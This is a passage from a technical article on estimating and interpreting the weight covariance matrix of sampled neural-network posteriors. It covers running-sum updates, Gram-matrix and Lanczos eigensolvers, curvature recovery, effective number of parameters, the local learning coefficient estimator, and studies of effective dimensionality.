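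With this shift, running sums are a reasonable choice. By Reichel's count, they need about half as many operations per draw as Welford's method, and they can process a saved block of draws in one matrix multiplication. In Reichel's tests on such blocks, running sums were 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as NumPy's standard covariance function. Welford's method is safer if the chain may drift far from w*.

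### Merging chains

Chan, Golub and LeVeque, in *Updating Formulae and a Pairwise Algorithm for Computing Sample Variances* (1979), showed how to combine the variances of two samples without returning to the data. For covariances, suppose chain A has K_A draws, mean w̄_A and centred sum M_A, and chain B has K_B, w̄_B and M_B. The centred sum of all the draws together is

M = M_A + M_B + [K_A K_B/(K_A + K_B)] (w̄_B − w̄_A)(w̄_B − w̄_A)ᵀ.

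If chain B has a single draw, M_B is zero and the formula reduces to Welford's update. The order of merging doesn't matter in exact arithmetic, so chains can run on separate machines. *Power Transform Revisited* (2025) recommends merging in a tree, first in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, because each draw's contribution is then rounded fewer times. Pyro, a probabilistic programming library, can merge statistics from different chains, but the class that does this tracks only the variances of individual parameters.

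Researchers could report either the pooled covariance, which includes the last term of the formula, or the within-chain covariance, which omits it. The pooled covariance therefore counts differences between the chains' means as part of the variance, while the within-chain covariance averages the spread of each chain around its own mean. The two agree if the chains are long enough, because every chain then has the same mean.

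With short chains in the two-weight valley, the pooled and within-chain variance estimates differ widely along the floor. Suppose ten chains start at the trained weights with η = 0.04 and run for 100 steps, all of which are recorded. Across the valley, both estimates are about 0.05. Along the floor, where the correct variance is 1, the expected pooled variance is 0.73 and the expected within-chain variance is 0.39. Each chain explores part of the floor, and the within-chain estimate leaves out the distances between those parts.

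The pooled covariance is a better estimate than the within-chain covariance as long as all the chains stay in one basin. If they have drifted into different basins, it mixes the distances between basins with the width of each. The means of C chains differ along at most C − 1 directions, so with four poorly converged chains, the differences between their means could produce the top three eigenvectors. A pooled variance much larger than the within-chain variance along an eigenvector is a sign of poor convergence or of chains in different basins.

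One matrix M is enough to compare the within-chain and pooled covariances. A researcher who runs the chains one after another can restart the mean with each chain but keep adding to the same M. M then gives the within-chain covariance, and the saved mean of each chain is used to calculate the between-chain term needed for the pooled covariance.

Either estimate also depends on which steps count as draws. TensorFlow's *tfp.experimental.mcmc.CovarianceReducer*, which updates a covariance during sampling, does not count the starting state. It can be combined with a component that discards the burn-in and then keeps only every nth step.

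### Memory and arithmetic

A float32 number takes four bytes, so Σ takes 4d² bytes. A network that maps images of 28 × 28 pixels directly to ten classes has 7,850 weights, including biases. Adding a hidden layer of 100 units raises the count to 79,510. The table compares the storage needed for Σ and for 1,000 saved draws.

| Weights | Covariance matrix Σ | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 7,850 | 0.25 GB | 0.03 GB |
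| 79,510 | 25 GB | 0.3 GB |
| 1 million | 4 TB | 4 GB |
| 1 billion | 4 million TB | 4 TB |

Σ is symmetric, so software can save half the space by storing one side of the diagonal. Using float64 doubles it again.

Updating the matrix also takes time. For the network with 79,510 weights, adding one outer product takes about 13 billion additions and multiplications, roughly 50 times as many as computing the gradient on a batch of 500 examples. Updating Σ at every step would therefore take up nearly all the computation. Successive steps are highly correlated, so updating Σ only every 50th step loses little information, and the updates then take about as much computation as the gradients.

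The easiest way to reduce both requirements is to study a subset of the weights, such as one layer or one attention head. A head with 10,000 weights needs a matrix of 0.4 GB, whatever the size of the rest of the network. The result depends on which weights the sampler moves. If it moves all the network's weights and the researcher records only the subset, the result is the corresponding block of Σ. If it moves only the subset and keeps the other weights fixed, the variances can be much smaller, as happens to w₁ in the two-weight valley when w₂ is fixed.

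### The Gram matrix of the draws

K draws vary in at most K − 1 directions, so nearly all of the d × d covariance matrix is redundant when d is much larger than K. All its nonzero eigenvalues can be computed from the K × K Gram matrix, whose entries are the inner products between draws.

Let X be the K × d matrix whose rows are the centred draws, w − w̄. The covariance matrix is Σ = XᵀX/(K − 1). Multiplying in the opposite order gives the Gram matrix, Q = XXᵀ/(K − 1). Suppose q is an eigenvector of Q with a nonzero eigenvalue s:

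XXᵀq/(K − 1) = sq.

Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

XᵀX(Xᵀq)/(K − 1) = s(Xᵀq), or Σ(Xᵀq) = s(Xᵀq).

The vector Xᵀq cannot be zero, because X times it is (K − 1)sq. It is therefore an eigenvector of Σ with the same eigenvalue s. The same argument works in the other direction, from Σ to Q, so the two matrices have exactly the same nonzero eigenvalues. If q has length 1, the squared length of Xᵀq is qᵀXXᵀq = (K − 1)s, and the unit eigenvector of Σ is

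v = Xᵀq / √((K − 1)s).

This formula writes v as a weighted sum of the centred draws, with the entries of q as the weights. Those entries are also proportional to the draws' positions along v, so plotting them in order shows how the chain moved along v.

For the three draws in the earlier table, the centred rows are (0.5, −0.4), (−0.7, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.4). The 3 × 3 Gram matrix has eigenvalues 0.857, 0.013 and 0. The first two match those of Σ, and the third is zero because the centred rows add up to zero. The Gram matrix is larger than Σ here, so it saves no memory. With 1,000 draws of a million weights, the Gram matrix takes 4 MB, while Σ takes 4 TB.

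The method gives the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors as the full sample covariance matrix, apart from rounding. The researcher must save the draws, which take 4 GB for a million weights. They needn't all be in memory at once, because Q is a sum of contributions from separate blocks of weights. A program can read one layer at a time from disk, multiply that layer's part of X by its own transpose, and add the results. SWAG, which approximates the posterior from the path of ordinary training, also saves space by storing a limited number of deviations instead of a full matrix.

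Feucht's *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* calls principal component analysis "almost exactly the same thing" as the singular value decomposition (SVD). The SVD factors X directly into the vectors q and v and a list of singular values, which equal √((K − 1)s). It is slower than using the Gram matrix but resolves small eigenvalues better, because forming XᵀX or XXᵀ squares the singular values. In float32, rounding errors then obscure any eigenvalue below about 10⁻⁷ of the largest.

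### Sketches and low-rank approximations

With a billion weights, even 1,000 draws are hard to store. A sketch avoids storing either the draws or the matrix. The researcher chooses a d × p matrix Ω of random numbers, where p might be 50, and accumulates only Y = MΩ. Each displacement u adds u(uᵀΩ) to Y, which takes about dp operations, and the program subtracts the contribution of the mean at the end. With a million weights and p = 50, Y takes 0.2 GB.

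Multiplying a random vector by M stretches it most along the directions of greatest variance, so the columns of Y lie mainly in the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors. The Nyström approximation to M is Y(ΩᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ, and a program can find its leading eigenvectors without forming the full matrix. The approximation is good if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. It is less useful when thousands of directions have variances close to 1/γ, because 50 columns can cover only an arbitrary selection of them.

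Another compact form keeps the variance of every weight and adds correlations along a few directions. *Covadapt*, a proposal on the forum of the statistical software Stan, uses it to precondition a sampler. In the proposal's notation, the matrix is

C = D(I + VSVᵀ − VVᵀ)D,

where D is a diagonal matrix of scales, V contains k perpendicular unit vectors as columns, and S is a diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues. After rescaling by D, every direction outside V has an eigenvalue of 1. With k = 20 and a million weights, this takes 84 MB. It suits a preconditioner, which only has to be roughly right, better than a measurement of the spectrum, since it assigns the same eigenvalue to everything it leaves out.

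### Power iteration and the Lanczos method

A full eigendecomposition of a d × d matrix takes a number of operations proportional to d³, and d³ is about 5 × 10¹⁴ for 79,510 weights. Finding only the top few eigenvectors takes far fewer operations. The simplest method is power iteration, which starts with a random vector x and repeatedly replaces it with Σx, rescaled to length 1.

This works because x is a combination of the eigenvectors of Σ, and each multiplication scales the component along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue. After t steps, the component along the second eigenvector has shrunk relative to the first by a factor of (s₂/s₁)ᵗ, and the others have shrunk at least as much. In the two-weight valley, starting from (1, 0) gives (0.52, −0.48) and then (0.5008, −0.4992) without rescaling. The second vector is within 0.1° of the valley floor, which runs along (1, −1).

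The eigenvalues there are 1 and 0.04. If they were 1 and 0.99, shrinking the unwanted component by a factor of 100 would take about 460 steps. To find k eigenvectors, a program can iterate k vectors together and make them perpendicular after each step, so that they don't all converge to the same eigenvector.

Power iteration discards each vector as soon as it has computed the next. The Lanczos method uses all of them. After t steps it has the space spanned by x, Σx, Σ²x and so on up to Σᵗ⁻¹x, and it finds the best approximations to the eigenvectors within that space. It builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors x₁, x₂, … by multiplying the latest one by Σ, subtracting its components along the latest two, and rescaling the remainder:

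bⱼxⱼ₊₁ = Σxⱼ − cⱼxⱼ − bⱼ₋₁xⱼ₋₁, where cⱼ = xⱼᵀΣxⱼ.

The number bⱼ is the length of the remainder. In exact arithmetic, Σxⱼ has no components along the vectors before xⱼ₋₁, so subtracting its components along xⱼ and xⱼ₋₁ is enough. The c's and b's form a small t × t matrix, with the c's on the diagonal and the b's directly above and below it. Its largest eigenvalues quickly approach those of Σ, and its eigenvectors give the weights for combining x₁, …, x_t into eigenvectors of Σ. When the two leading eigenvalues are 1 and 0.99, a few dozen steps usually suffice instead of hundreds. Rounding gradually makes the vectors less perpendicular, which can produce false copies of an eigenvalue. Practical programs correct for this.

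Both methods use Σ only to multiply vectors, so the program can compute Σx from the saved draws as Xᵀ(Xx)/(K − 1) without forming Σ. For 1,000 draws of a million weights, this takes about 4 billion operations per step, which is little work for a modern GPU.

### Unstable eigenvectors and the two ends of the spectrum

If two eigenvalues are equal, any combination of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the individual vectors have no special meaning. If the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small error in the matrix can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. To a first approximation, an error matrix E rotates the top eigenvector v₁ towards v₂ by v₁ᵀEv₂/(s₁ − s₂) radians.

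Suppose the true variances along two perpendicular directions are 1 and 0.99 with no covariance between them, but the estimated matrix has a covariance of 0.01. The eigenvalues become 1.006 and 0.984, which are accurate to within 1%, but the eigenvectors rotate by 32°, too far for the first-order formula to describe well. With variances of 1 and 0.04, as in the valley, the same error rotates them by only 0.6°.

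The largest eigenvalues of Σ are often nearly equal, because unused directions all have variance 1/γ and a network can have thousands of them. The top few eigenvectors of the sample matrix are then whichever directions happened to vary most in those draws, and another run would give different ones. The space spanned by all the eigenvectors with these nearly equal eigenvalues can still be stable. A researcher can compare two runs by collecting the leading eigenvectors of each as the columns of matrices V and V′ and computing the singular values of VᵀV′. These are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces, and they are all 1 if the spaces coincide.

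The leading eigenvectors of Σ also give only the loosest directions. Researchers who want to know which combinations of weights the network depends on need the stiff directions, which are the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These are much harder to estimate because of minibatch noise and because having fewer draws than weights produces zero eigenvalues. They are also harder to compute, because efficient methods for finding small eigenvalues usually solve equations involving Σ instead of multiplying by it, and this requires a matrix without zero eigenvalues.

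The Hessian H is often better for finding the stiffest directions, because they correspond to its largest eigenvalues. The Lanczos method needs only products of the form Hx, which software can compute by differentiating the gradient along x, without forming H. However, the Hessian describes the loss's curvature at a single point, whereas Σ describes the region that the chain has explored.

### The CovarianceAccumulator in Timaeus' library

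Version 1 of *DevInterp* includes a class called CovarianceAccumulator, a callback that the sampler runs at every draw to build up Σ. The user gives it the total number of weights to include and a list of accessors, which are functions that take the network and return the chosen weights, such as a single layer's weight matrix. By default the class computes three eigenvalues. Related classes handle pairs of layers and the weights within each attention head.

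The accessors determine only which weights CovarianceAccumulator records. Unless the user also restricts the sampler, it still moves the other weights, so the result is a block of the full Σ. Most of the library's other callbacks require the number of chains as an argument, but CovarianceAccumulator doesn't, so it presumably pools the draws from all chains.

Timaeus' documentation describes the computation as iterative but doesn't specify the update rule or the eigensolver. Users can check for cancellation by passing in artificial draws of a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0001. If the reported variance is far from 10⁻⁸, the class is probably using unshifted running sums in float32.

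The default settings can also underestimate variance. The version 1 sampler runs ten chains of 100 draws, with no burn-in and one step between draws. The valley calculation above used these settings, and its pooled variance along the floor was 27% too low. Real networks have directions that take far longer to explore. If many directions are unused, the three leading eigenvectors could be an arbitrary selection from the plateau, so it makes sense to request more of them and check whether the eigenvalues level off.

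Version 2.0, released in 2026, replaces callbacks with a pipeline that saves the loss on every token, from which the user computes quantities such as the LLC. The weight-covariance classes appear to be gone. The feature list includes covariances between the losses on different examples but none between weights, and the migration guide lists SamplerCallback, the class on which the old callbacks were built, as replaced. Users can't recover the weight covariance from the saved losses, because many different weight settings can produce the same losses.

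Version 2.0 allows sampling over selected weights, such as one attention head, with the rest of the network fixed. Even if a user added code to record the weights, this would give the smaller, conditional variances.

Researchers who need Σ can still use version 1 or write their own callback. For example, bfpill (2025) provides a callback that records losses on individual inputs. At each draw, the sampler passes it the chain number, the draw number and the current network. A similar callback could save the chosen weights to disk with a few lines of code. Researchers could then apply the Gram matrix method to the saved draws and use the chain numbers to compare the pooled and within-chain covariances.

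## From eigenvalues to curvature and effective dimension

In a quadratic basin, the weight covariance matrix Σ and the Hessian H have the same eigenvectors, and a formula with two constants, nβ and γ, converts the eigenvalues of one into those of the other. Several measures of a network's effective dimension are sums over these eigenvalues.

### The covariance matrix as an inverse

Near a minimum w*, the loss at a displacement u is L(w*) + uᵀHu/2. Substituting this into the local posterior and dropping the constant gives

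p(u) ∝ exp( −nβ uᵀHu/2 − γuᵀu/2 ) = exp( −uᵀ(nβH + γI)u/2 ).

A Gaussian with covariance Σ and mean zero has a density proportional to exp(−uᵀΣ⁻¹u/2). Comparing the exponents gives

Σ = (nβH + γI)⁻¹.

The precision matrix is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Here the data contribute nβH to the precision, and localisation contributes γ in every direction. Adding γI and inverting change the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, so if Hv = hv, then Σv = sv, where s = 1/(nβh + γ).

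Suppose a network has five weights and its Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 1, 0.1, 0 and 0. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the variances along the five eigenvectors are 0.001, 0.0099, 0.091, 1 and 1. Across the first three directions, curvature varies by a factor of 100 and variance by a factor of 91. The two flat directions have the maximum variance, 1/γ.

Training rarely stops exactly at a minimum. If the loss has a small gradient g at w*, the centre of the cloud moves to w* − nβΣg, but Σ stays the same. The curvature can also be slightly negative in some directions, which makes their variances exceed 1/γ. In the example, a curvature of −0.005 would give a variance of 2. At −0.01, localisation would no longer outweigh the negative curvature, and the quadratic approximation would give no finite variance.

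### Recovering the curvature

Solving s = 1/(nβh + γ) for h gives

h = (1/s − γ)/nβ.

For the third direction of the example, the formula gives a curvature of (1/0.0909 − 1)/100 = 0.1. The formula is exact, but a small relative error in the variance s produces a relative error in the curvature h that is 1 + γ/(nβh) times as large. This factor is 1.1 when h = 0.1 and 101 when h = 0.0001.

Even a perfect sampler leaves some error in s, because the number of draws is finite. With 200 independent draws, the standard error of a variance is about 10%. A flat direction might have a sampled variance of 0.9 or 1.1, which the formula would convert to curvatures of 0.0011 and −0.0009. These draws therefore can't distinguish curvatures below about 0.001 from zero. With K independent draws, the smallest detectable curvature is about γ√(2/K)/nβ. Lowering γ or raising nβ reduces this limit, but either change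 also makes the chain slower to explore the loose directions relative to the largest stable step.

In the stiffest directions, the sampler's errors dominate. Each step of SGLD adds noise of variance η, so no direction can have a sampled variance below η, and the recovered curvature can't exceed (1/η − γ)/nβ. With exact gradients and η = 0.001, the stiffest direction in the example has a sampled variance of 0.00133 instead of 0.001, which gives a curvature of 7.5 instead of 10. The known formula for the step-size error doesn't fully solve the problem, because sampled variance increases with curvature once the chain overshoots the minimum at every step, and a direction with a curvature of 30 would have the same sampled variance as this one.

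Minibatch noise makes this worse. In the earlier calculation with nβ = 4,600, the two errors together made the stiffest variance 4.4 times too large, so the recovered curvature would be 2.3 instead of 10. If there are fewer draws than weights, Σ also has zero eigenvalues, for which the formula gives infinite curvature. The inversion is therefore most reliable for directions of intermediate stiffness, where nβh is at least as large as γ but well below 1/η.

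The formula applies only to eigenvectors. In the two-weight valley, the variance of w₁ alone is 0.52, which would give a curvature of 0.077, but the actual curvature along the w₁ axis is 1. Applying the formula to the variances of individual weights can underestimate their curvatures but never overestimate them, because each variance includes movement that is possible only when other weights change too.

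### The effective number of parameters

The precision in each direction, nβh + γ, comes partly from the data and partly from localisation. The data's share is nβh/(nβh + γ), which is close to 1 in a stiff direction and 0 in an unused one. The sum of these shares is the effective number of parameters. Localisation's share is γ/(nβh + γ), or γs, so the data's share is also 1 − γs. Summing over all d directions gives

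sum of nβh/(nβh + γ) = sum of (1 − γs) = d − γ tr Σ,

where the trace, tr Σ, is the sum of the variances. The table works this out for the five directions.

| Curvature h | Precision nβh + γ | Variance s | Data's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,001 | 0.0010 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 101 | 0.0099 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.0909 | 0.909 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | **2.10** | **2.90** |

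The effective number is 2.90, which agrees with 5 − 1 × 2.10. It is slightly below 3 because localisation still has some influence in the third direction.

The formula d − γ tr Σ comes from *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991), where the Gaussian is a prior centred on zero, equivalent to weight decay, rather than a pull towards trained weights. *Bayesian Interpolation* (MacKay, 1992) gives a fuller derivation and attributes the framework to Gull and Skilling. In a linear model, the prior pulls a fitted parameter towards zero, and the data's share is the fraction of its best-fit value that remains. With a share of 0.909, the most probable value is 91% of the value that fits the data best.

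MacKay used the effective number of parameters to estimate how noisy the data are. A fitted curve follows some of the noise, so its errors on the training data underestimate the noise. With N data points and k fitted parameters, statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the sum of squared errors by N − k, but that makes no sense if there are more parameters than data points. MacKay showed that the most probable noise variance is the sum of squared errors divided by N minus the effective number. This works because a parameter fits about one data point's worth of noise if the data determine it well, and none if only the prior determines it.

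As the prior weakens, the count rises from 0 towards the number of parameters that the data constrain at all. MacKay chose the prior's strength by maximising the probability of the data. Researchers who sample a local posterior usually choose γ to keep the chain near w*, so their count lacks that justification. It measures how many directions the data determine more strongly than that γ does.

### The estimator of the local learning coefficient

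The usual estimate of the LLC needs only the losses of the draws:

estimated λ = nβ × (average sampled loss − loss at w*).

This works because the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ, so the volume of a thin shell at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The posterior multiplies that volume by exp(−nβε). The resulting distribution of ε has mean exactly λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. This argument ignores localisation and any logarithmic factor in the volume.

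Lau and colleagues derived the estimator from the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight near w*. For large n, the free energy is approximately nL(w*) + λ log n. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, had shown that the average of nL over draws at β = 1/log n has the same leading terms. Lau and colleagues therefore set β to 1/log n, subtracted nL(w*) from this average, and divided by log n to estimate λ.

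In a quadratic basin, each direction adds nβhs/2 to the estimate, which equals half of nβh/(nβh + γ). The estimate is therefore half the effective number of parameters. In the example it is 1.45, while the exact LLC is 1.5, half the number of curved directions. The three curved directions make nearly equal contributions of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.45, an effect physicists call equipartition of energy. One direction is 100 times as steep as another, but steeper directions have proportionally smaller variances.

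| nβ (with γ = 1) | Effective number | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 1.49 |

The estimate approaches 1.5 as nβ rises, and a single run can show how close it is to this plateau. Ji and colleagues show that, for any loss function, the estimate's growth rate with respect to the natural logarithm of nβ equals the estimate minus the variance of nβL across draws. At nβ = 100, the estimate is 1.45 and the variance is 1.40, so the rate is only 0.05. The test requires an accurate loss for each draw, because losses from small batches vary more and inflate the variance.

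We can therefore calculate the effective number from the weights, as d − γ tr Σ, or from the losses, as twice the LLC estimate. The first calculation is sensitive to errors in unused directions. Suppose the data firmly determine 1,000 directions in a network with a million weights and leave the other 999,000 unused. If the chain stops when the variances in the unused directions have reached 99% of their final value, d − γ tr Σ gives about 11,000 instead of 1,000. The LLC estimate is unchanged because unused directions don't affect the loss, but it is sensitive to errors in stiff directions. In the five-direction example, a step size of 0.001 raises it from 1.45 to 1.63, above the exact LLC, while d − γ tr Σ stays at 2.90. A clear disagreement between the two calculations suggests that the chain has not converged, the steps are too large or the loss is not quadratic.

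The LLC estimate also assumes that w* is a minimum. Ji and colleagues consider a single direction with curvature 1 whose minimum lies a distance b from w*. With nβ = 100 and γ = 1, the estimate is about 0.5 − 50b². If b is more than about 0.1, only one standard deviation of the posterior, the estimate is negative because the draws have a lower average loss than the trained weights. The variance around the draws' own mean is still 1/101, so the covariance matrix gives the correct share, 0.99.

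Lau and colleagues found that their estimates matched the known values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. They also applied the estimator to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower estimate and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true LLC of this network is unknown, so Lau and colleagues compared the estimates only with each other.

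### Counting the loose directions

The participation ratio, (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²), measures how many directions the variance is spread over. It equals m when m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. In the example, tr Σ is 2.102 and tr(Σ²), the sum of the squared variances, is 2.008, so the ratio is 2.20, nearly all of it from the two flat directions.

The participation ratio counts loose directions because they have the largest variances, whereas the effective number and the LLC estimate count stiff ones. In the million-weight network, the participation ratio would be about 999,000 and the effective number about 1,000. A high participation ratio therefore doesn't mean a network uses many of its weights. Replacing Σ with H in the formula would emphasise the stiff directions, but the ratio would then be only 1.22 there, because the steepest direction dominates the sum. The effective number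 avoids this because it counts each direction at most once, however steep it is.

The exact complement of the effective number is γ tr Σ, not the participation ratio. It measures how many directions localisation controls, which is 2.10 in the example. Calculating γ tr Σ requires the correct value of γ, whereas doubling every variance would leave the participation ratio unchanged.

The few leading eigenvalues that software reports are not enough to compute any of these measures. In the example, the top three are 1, 1 and 0.091. The other two must lie between 0 and 0.091, so the effective number is between 2.73 and 2.91. This range is narrow only because the example has five weights. If the top three eigenvalues of a million-weight network are all 1/γ, the effective number could be anything from 0 to 999,997.

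tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the individual weights, so a program can calculate it without eigenvalues, storing two numbers per weight. The participation ratio also requires tr(Σ²), which is the sum of the squared entries of the Gram matrix of the draws. But K draws can't give a participation ratio above K − 1, so 200 draws would give at most 199 for the million-weight network instead of 999,000.

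### Effective dimensionality and generalisation

Interest in MacKay's count revived when researchers tried to explain why networks with more weights than training examples still perform well on new data. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) defines the effective dimensionality of a matrix as the sum of h/(h + z) over its eigenvalues h, where z is a positive constant. For the Hessian with z = γ/(nβ), this sum is the effective number of parameters. The paper also defines posterior contraction as the total prior variance minus the total posterior variance. With a prior variance of 1/γ in each direction, the contraction is d/γ − tr Σ, which equals the effective number of parameters divided by γ.

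For a linear model with k parameters and n < k data points, Maddox and colleagues prove that the posterior variance equals the prior variance in k − n directions. Moving the parameters along those directions doesn't change the model's predictions on the training data. They tested similar ideas on neural networks, in one case by drawing 2,000 samples from the posterior of a small network with two hidden layers. As they increased the amount of training data, the effective dimensionality of the sample covariance fell, while that of the Hessian rose. Σ = (nβH + γI)⁻¹ predicts this, but the experiment confirms only the direction of the changes.

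In another experiment, Maddox and colleagues took a classifier with 2,181 weights and moved the weights a distance of about 10, half the length of the weight vector, within the space of the 500 directions of lowest curvature. The network still classified every point the same way. A move of 0.1 within the space of the three directions of highest curvature changed its decisions substantially. They also perturbed a network with about 62,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10, in all directions except the 200 of highest curvature, and more than 99% of its classifications stayed the same.

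Their main result concerns double descent, in which a network's test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, effective dimensionality fell along with the test loss, even though the number of weights kept rising. They also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks, and repeated the first experiment with 20% of the labels corrupted. The table shows how several measures correlate with test loss among networks whose training loss was below 0.1.

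| Measure | Varying width | Varying width, corrupted labels | Varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimensionality | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Flatness | −0.84 | 0.66 | −0.86 |
| Path-norm | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The flatness measure is based on the largest random perturbation that raises the training error by no more than 0.1 on average. The path-norm depends only on the sizes of the weights along the paths from input to output. Effective dimensionality predicted test loss much more consistently than flatness did, but the logarithm of the path-norm did as well or better in all three experiments. Maddox and colleagues prefer effective dimensionality because it offers an explanation for good generalisation, and they consider the log path-norm sensitive to experimental details. The correlations alone don't show that this explanation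 is correct.

Maddox and colleagues calculated only about 100 of the largest Hessian eigenvalues for each network, on the assumption that the rest contribute little. Their estimates therefore can't be much above 100. The assumption is safe if a wide gap separates a few large eigenvalues from a mass of values near zero, a pattern they describe as typical. Without that gap, a million directions contributing 0.001 each would add 1,000 to the count. Effective dimensionality also depends on how the network is parameterised, so they compare only networks with the same parameterisation.

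### Does a network have a definite dimension?

In the five-direction example, the effective number settles at 3 because there is a gap between the smallest nonzero curvature, 0.1, and zero. Counting nonzero curvatures is not useful in a real network. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) remark in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* that the Hessian of a trained network almost certainly has no eigenvalues of exactly zero, although many are tiny. Symmetries such as the rescaling of ReLU units guarantee exact zeros only where the gradient vanishes, and training rarely reaches such a point. Any useful count therefore needs a threshold. In the effective number the threshold is γ/nβ, and a direction with exactly that curvature counts as one half.

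The effective number is approximately (nβ/γ) tr H when every curvature is far below the threshold, so the steepest directions dominate it, and approximately the rank of H, regardless of steepness, when every nonzero curvature is far above. Measures at these two extremes can behave differently in the same network. Saghir and colleagues trained image classifiers by stochastic gradient descent and by natural gradient descent, which rescales each step according to the local curvature. Natural gradient descent led to a higher LLC estimate and a higher Hessian trace. During training, however, the LLC estimates levelled off while the trace continued to fall. This could happen if the large curvatures shrank but stayed above the threshold. In the five-direction example, halving every curvature halves the trace but lowers the effective number only from 2.90 to 2.81.

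Ji and colleagues measured how the count depends on the threshold in Pythia-1B. They examined each of its 144 components separately. These are 128 attention heads with 2.1 million weights each and 16 multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with 33.6 million each. Their loss measures how far the model's predictions on sequences of nested brackets move from the original ones when a component's weights change. The trained weights exactly minimize this loss, and its Hessian at that point is the Fisher matrix, F. They scaled each weight by the typical size of the weights in its matrix, so their values of nβ/γ cannot be compared directly with those of other studies.

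Ji and colleagues estimated the effective number without finding all the eigenvalues. Their method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, starts from a random vector and takes 32 Lanczos steps, which produce a 32 × 32 matrix. A weighted sum over this matrix's eigenvalues approximates the corresponding sum over the full spectrum. They averaged the results from four random vectors. At nβ/γ = 1 million, estimates from individual vectors typically differed from one another by only 1% to 2%.

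The table shows how much the count grew each time nβ/γ increased tenfold, for components of the fully trained model.

| Increase in nβ/γ | Five-direction example | Pythia-1B components |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | × 1.03 | × 6.7 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | × 1.00 | × 4.8 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | × 1.00 | × 3.9 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | × 1.00 | × 4.0 |
| 1 million to 10 million | × 1.00 | × 6.7 |
| 10 million to 100 million | × 1.00 | × 8.4 |

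The count grew roughly as the 0.6th power of nβ/γ between 10,000 and 1 million. The spectrum has no gap, so lowering the threshold always adds more directions. For a typical attention head, these figures imply an effective number of about 300 at nβ/γ = 10,000 and about 4,300 at 1 million. Above 1 million, the growth speeds up as the many tiny eigenvalues, some as small as 10⁻⁹, begin to contribute. The count must eventually level off at the rank of the matrix, but it showed no sign of doing so at 100 million.

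These results come from one model and one artificial task, though an independent set of bracket sequences gave similar results. They are strong evidence against treating the effective number as a fixed property of these components. They also explain why LLC estimates can drift steadily as γ changes, since the estimate in a quadratic basin depends only on nβ/γ. The gap that Maddox and colleagues describe may still exist in smaller networks or in whole image classifiers, but researchers should check for it by varying nβ/γ before reporting a dimension.

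The count can still be informative at a fixed setting. Ji and colleagues compared its changes during training with changes in how much the model's predictions depended on each component. They measured this dependence by setting the component's output to zero. At nβ/γ = 1 million, the median correlation was 0.40 after they adjusted for the overall progress of training and other factors, but it was only 0.09 among the 26 components they had identified as carrying out the bracket task. As these components became more important, the loss mostly grew steeper in directions that the data already determined, which hardly changes the count.

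## Minima where the loss is not quadratic

The conversion between variance and curvature assumes that the loss is quadratic near the trained weights. If the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, the conversion predicts a variance of 1/γ along that eigenvector, as though the loss were flat in that direction. But the loss may still rise, only more slowly than a quadratic, or it may be flat along a path that curves or crosses another flat path. In the examples of these cases below, γ is small enough to ignore unless a value is given.

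### A fourth-power minimum

For L = w⁴, the posterior is proportional to exp(−nβw⁴). Substituting x = (nβ)^(1/4) w removes nβ from the exponent, so the distribution has the same shape at every temperature and only its width changes. The variance is

s = [Γ(3/4)/Γ(1/4)] / √(nβ) ≈ 0.338/√(nβ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The variance is 0.034 at nβ = 100 and 0.0034 at nβ = 10,000. A hundredfold rise in nβ therefore shrinks it only tenfold, whereas the variance for L = w² would shrink a hundredfold.

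The true curvature at the minimum is zero, but someone who assumed a quadratic basin would infer curvatures of 0.30 and 0.030 from these two variances. The inferred curvature depends on the temperature of the run.

For L = w^(2k), the same substitution gives a variance proportional to (nβ)^(−1/k). This direction adds 1/(2k) to the LLC, so the slope of log s against log nβ is −1/k, or minus twice that contribution.

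| Loss along the direction | Fall in variance when nβ rises 100-fold | Slope | Contribution to the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 100-fold | −1 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 10-fold | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| w⁶ | 4.6-fold | −1/3 | 1/6 |
| Level | None (variance stays at 1/γ) | 0 | 0 |

### Temperature scans

A researcher can look for these exponents by repeating the sampling at several values of nβ, with γ fixed, and plotting the variance vᵀΣv along each direction v against nβ on logarithmic axes. It is best to use the same directions at every temperature, because eigenvalues that shrink at different rates can swap places in the ranking.

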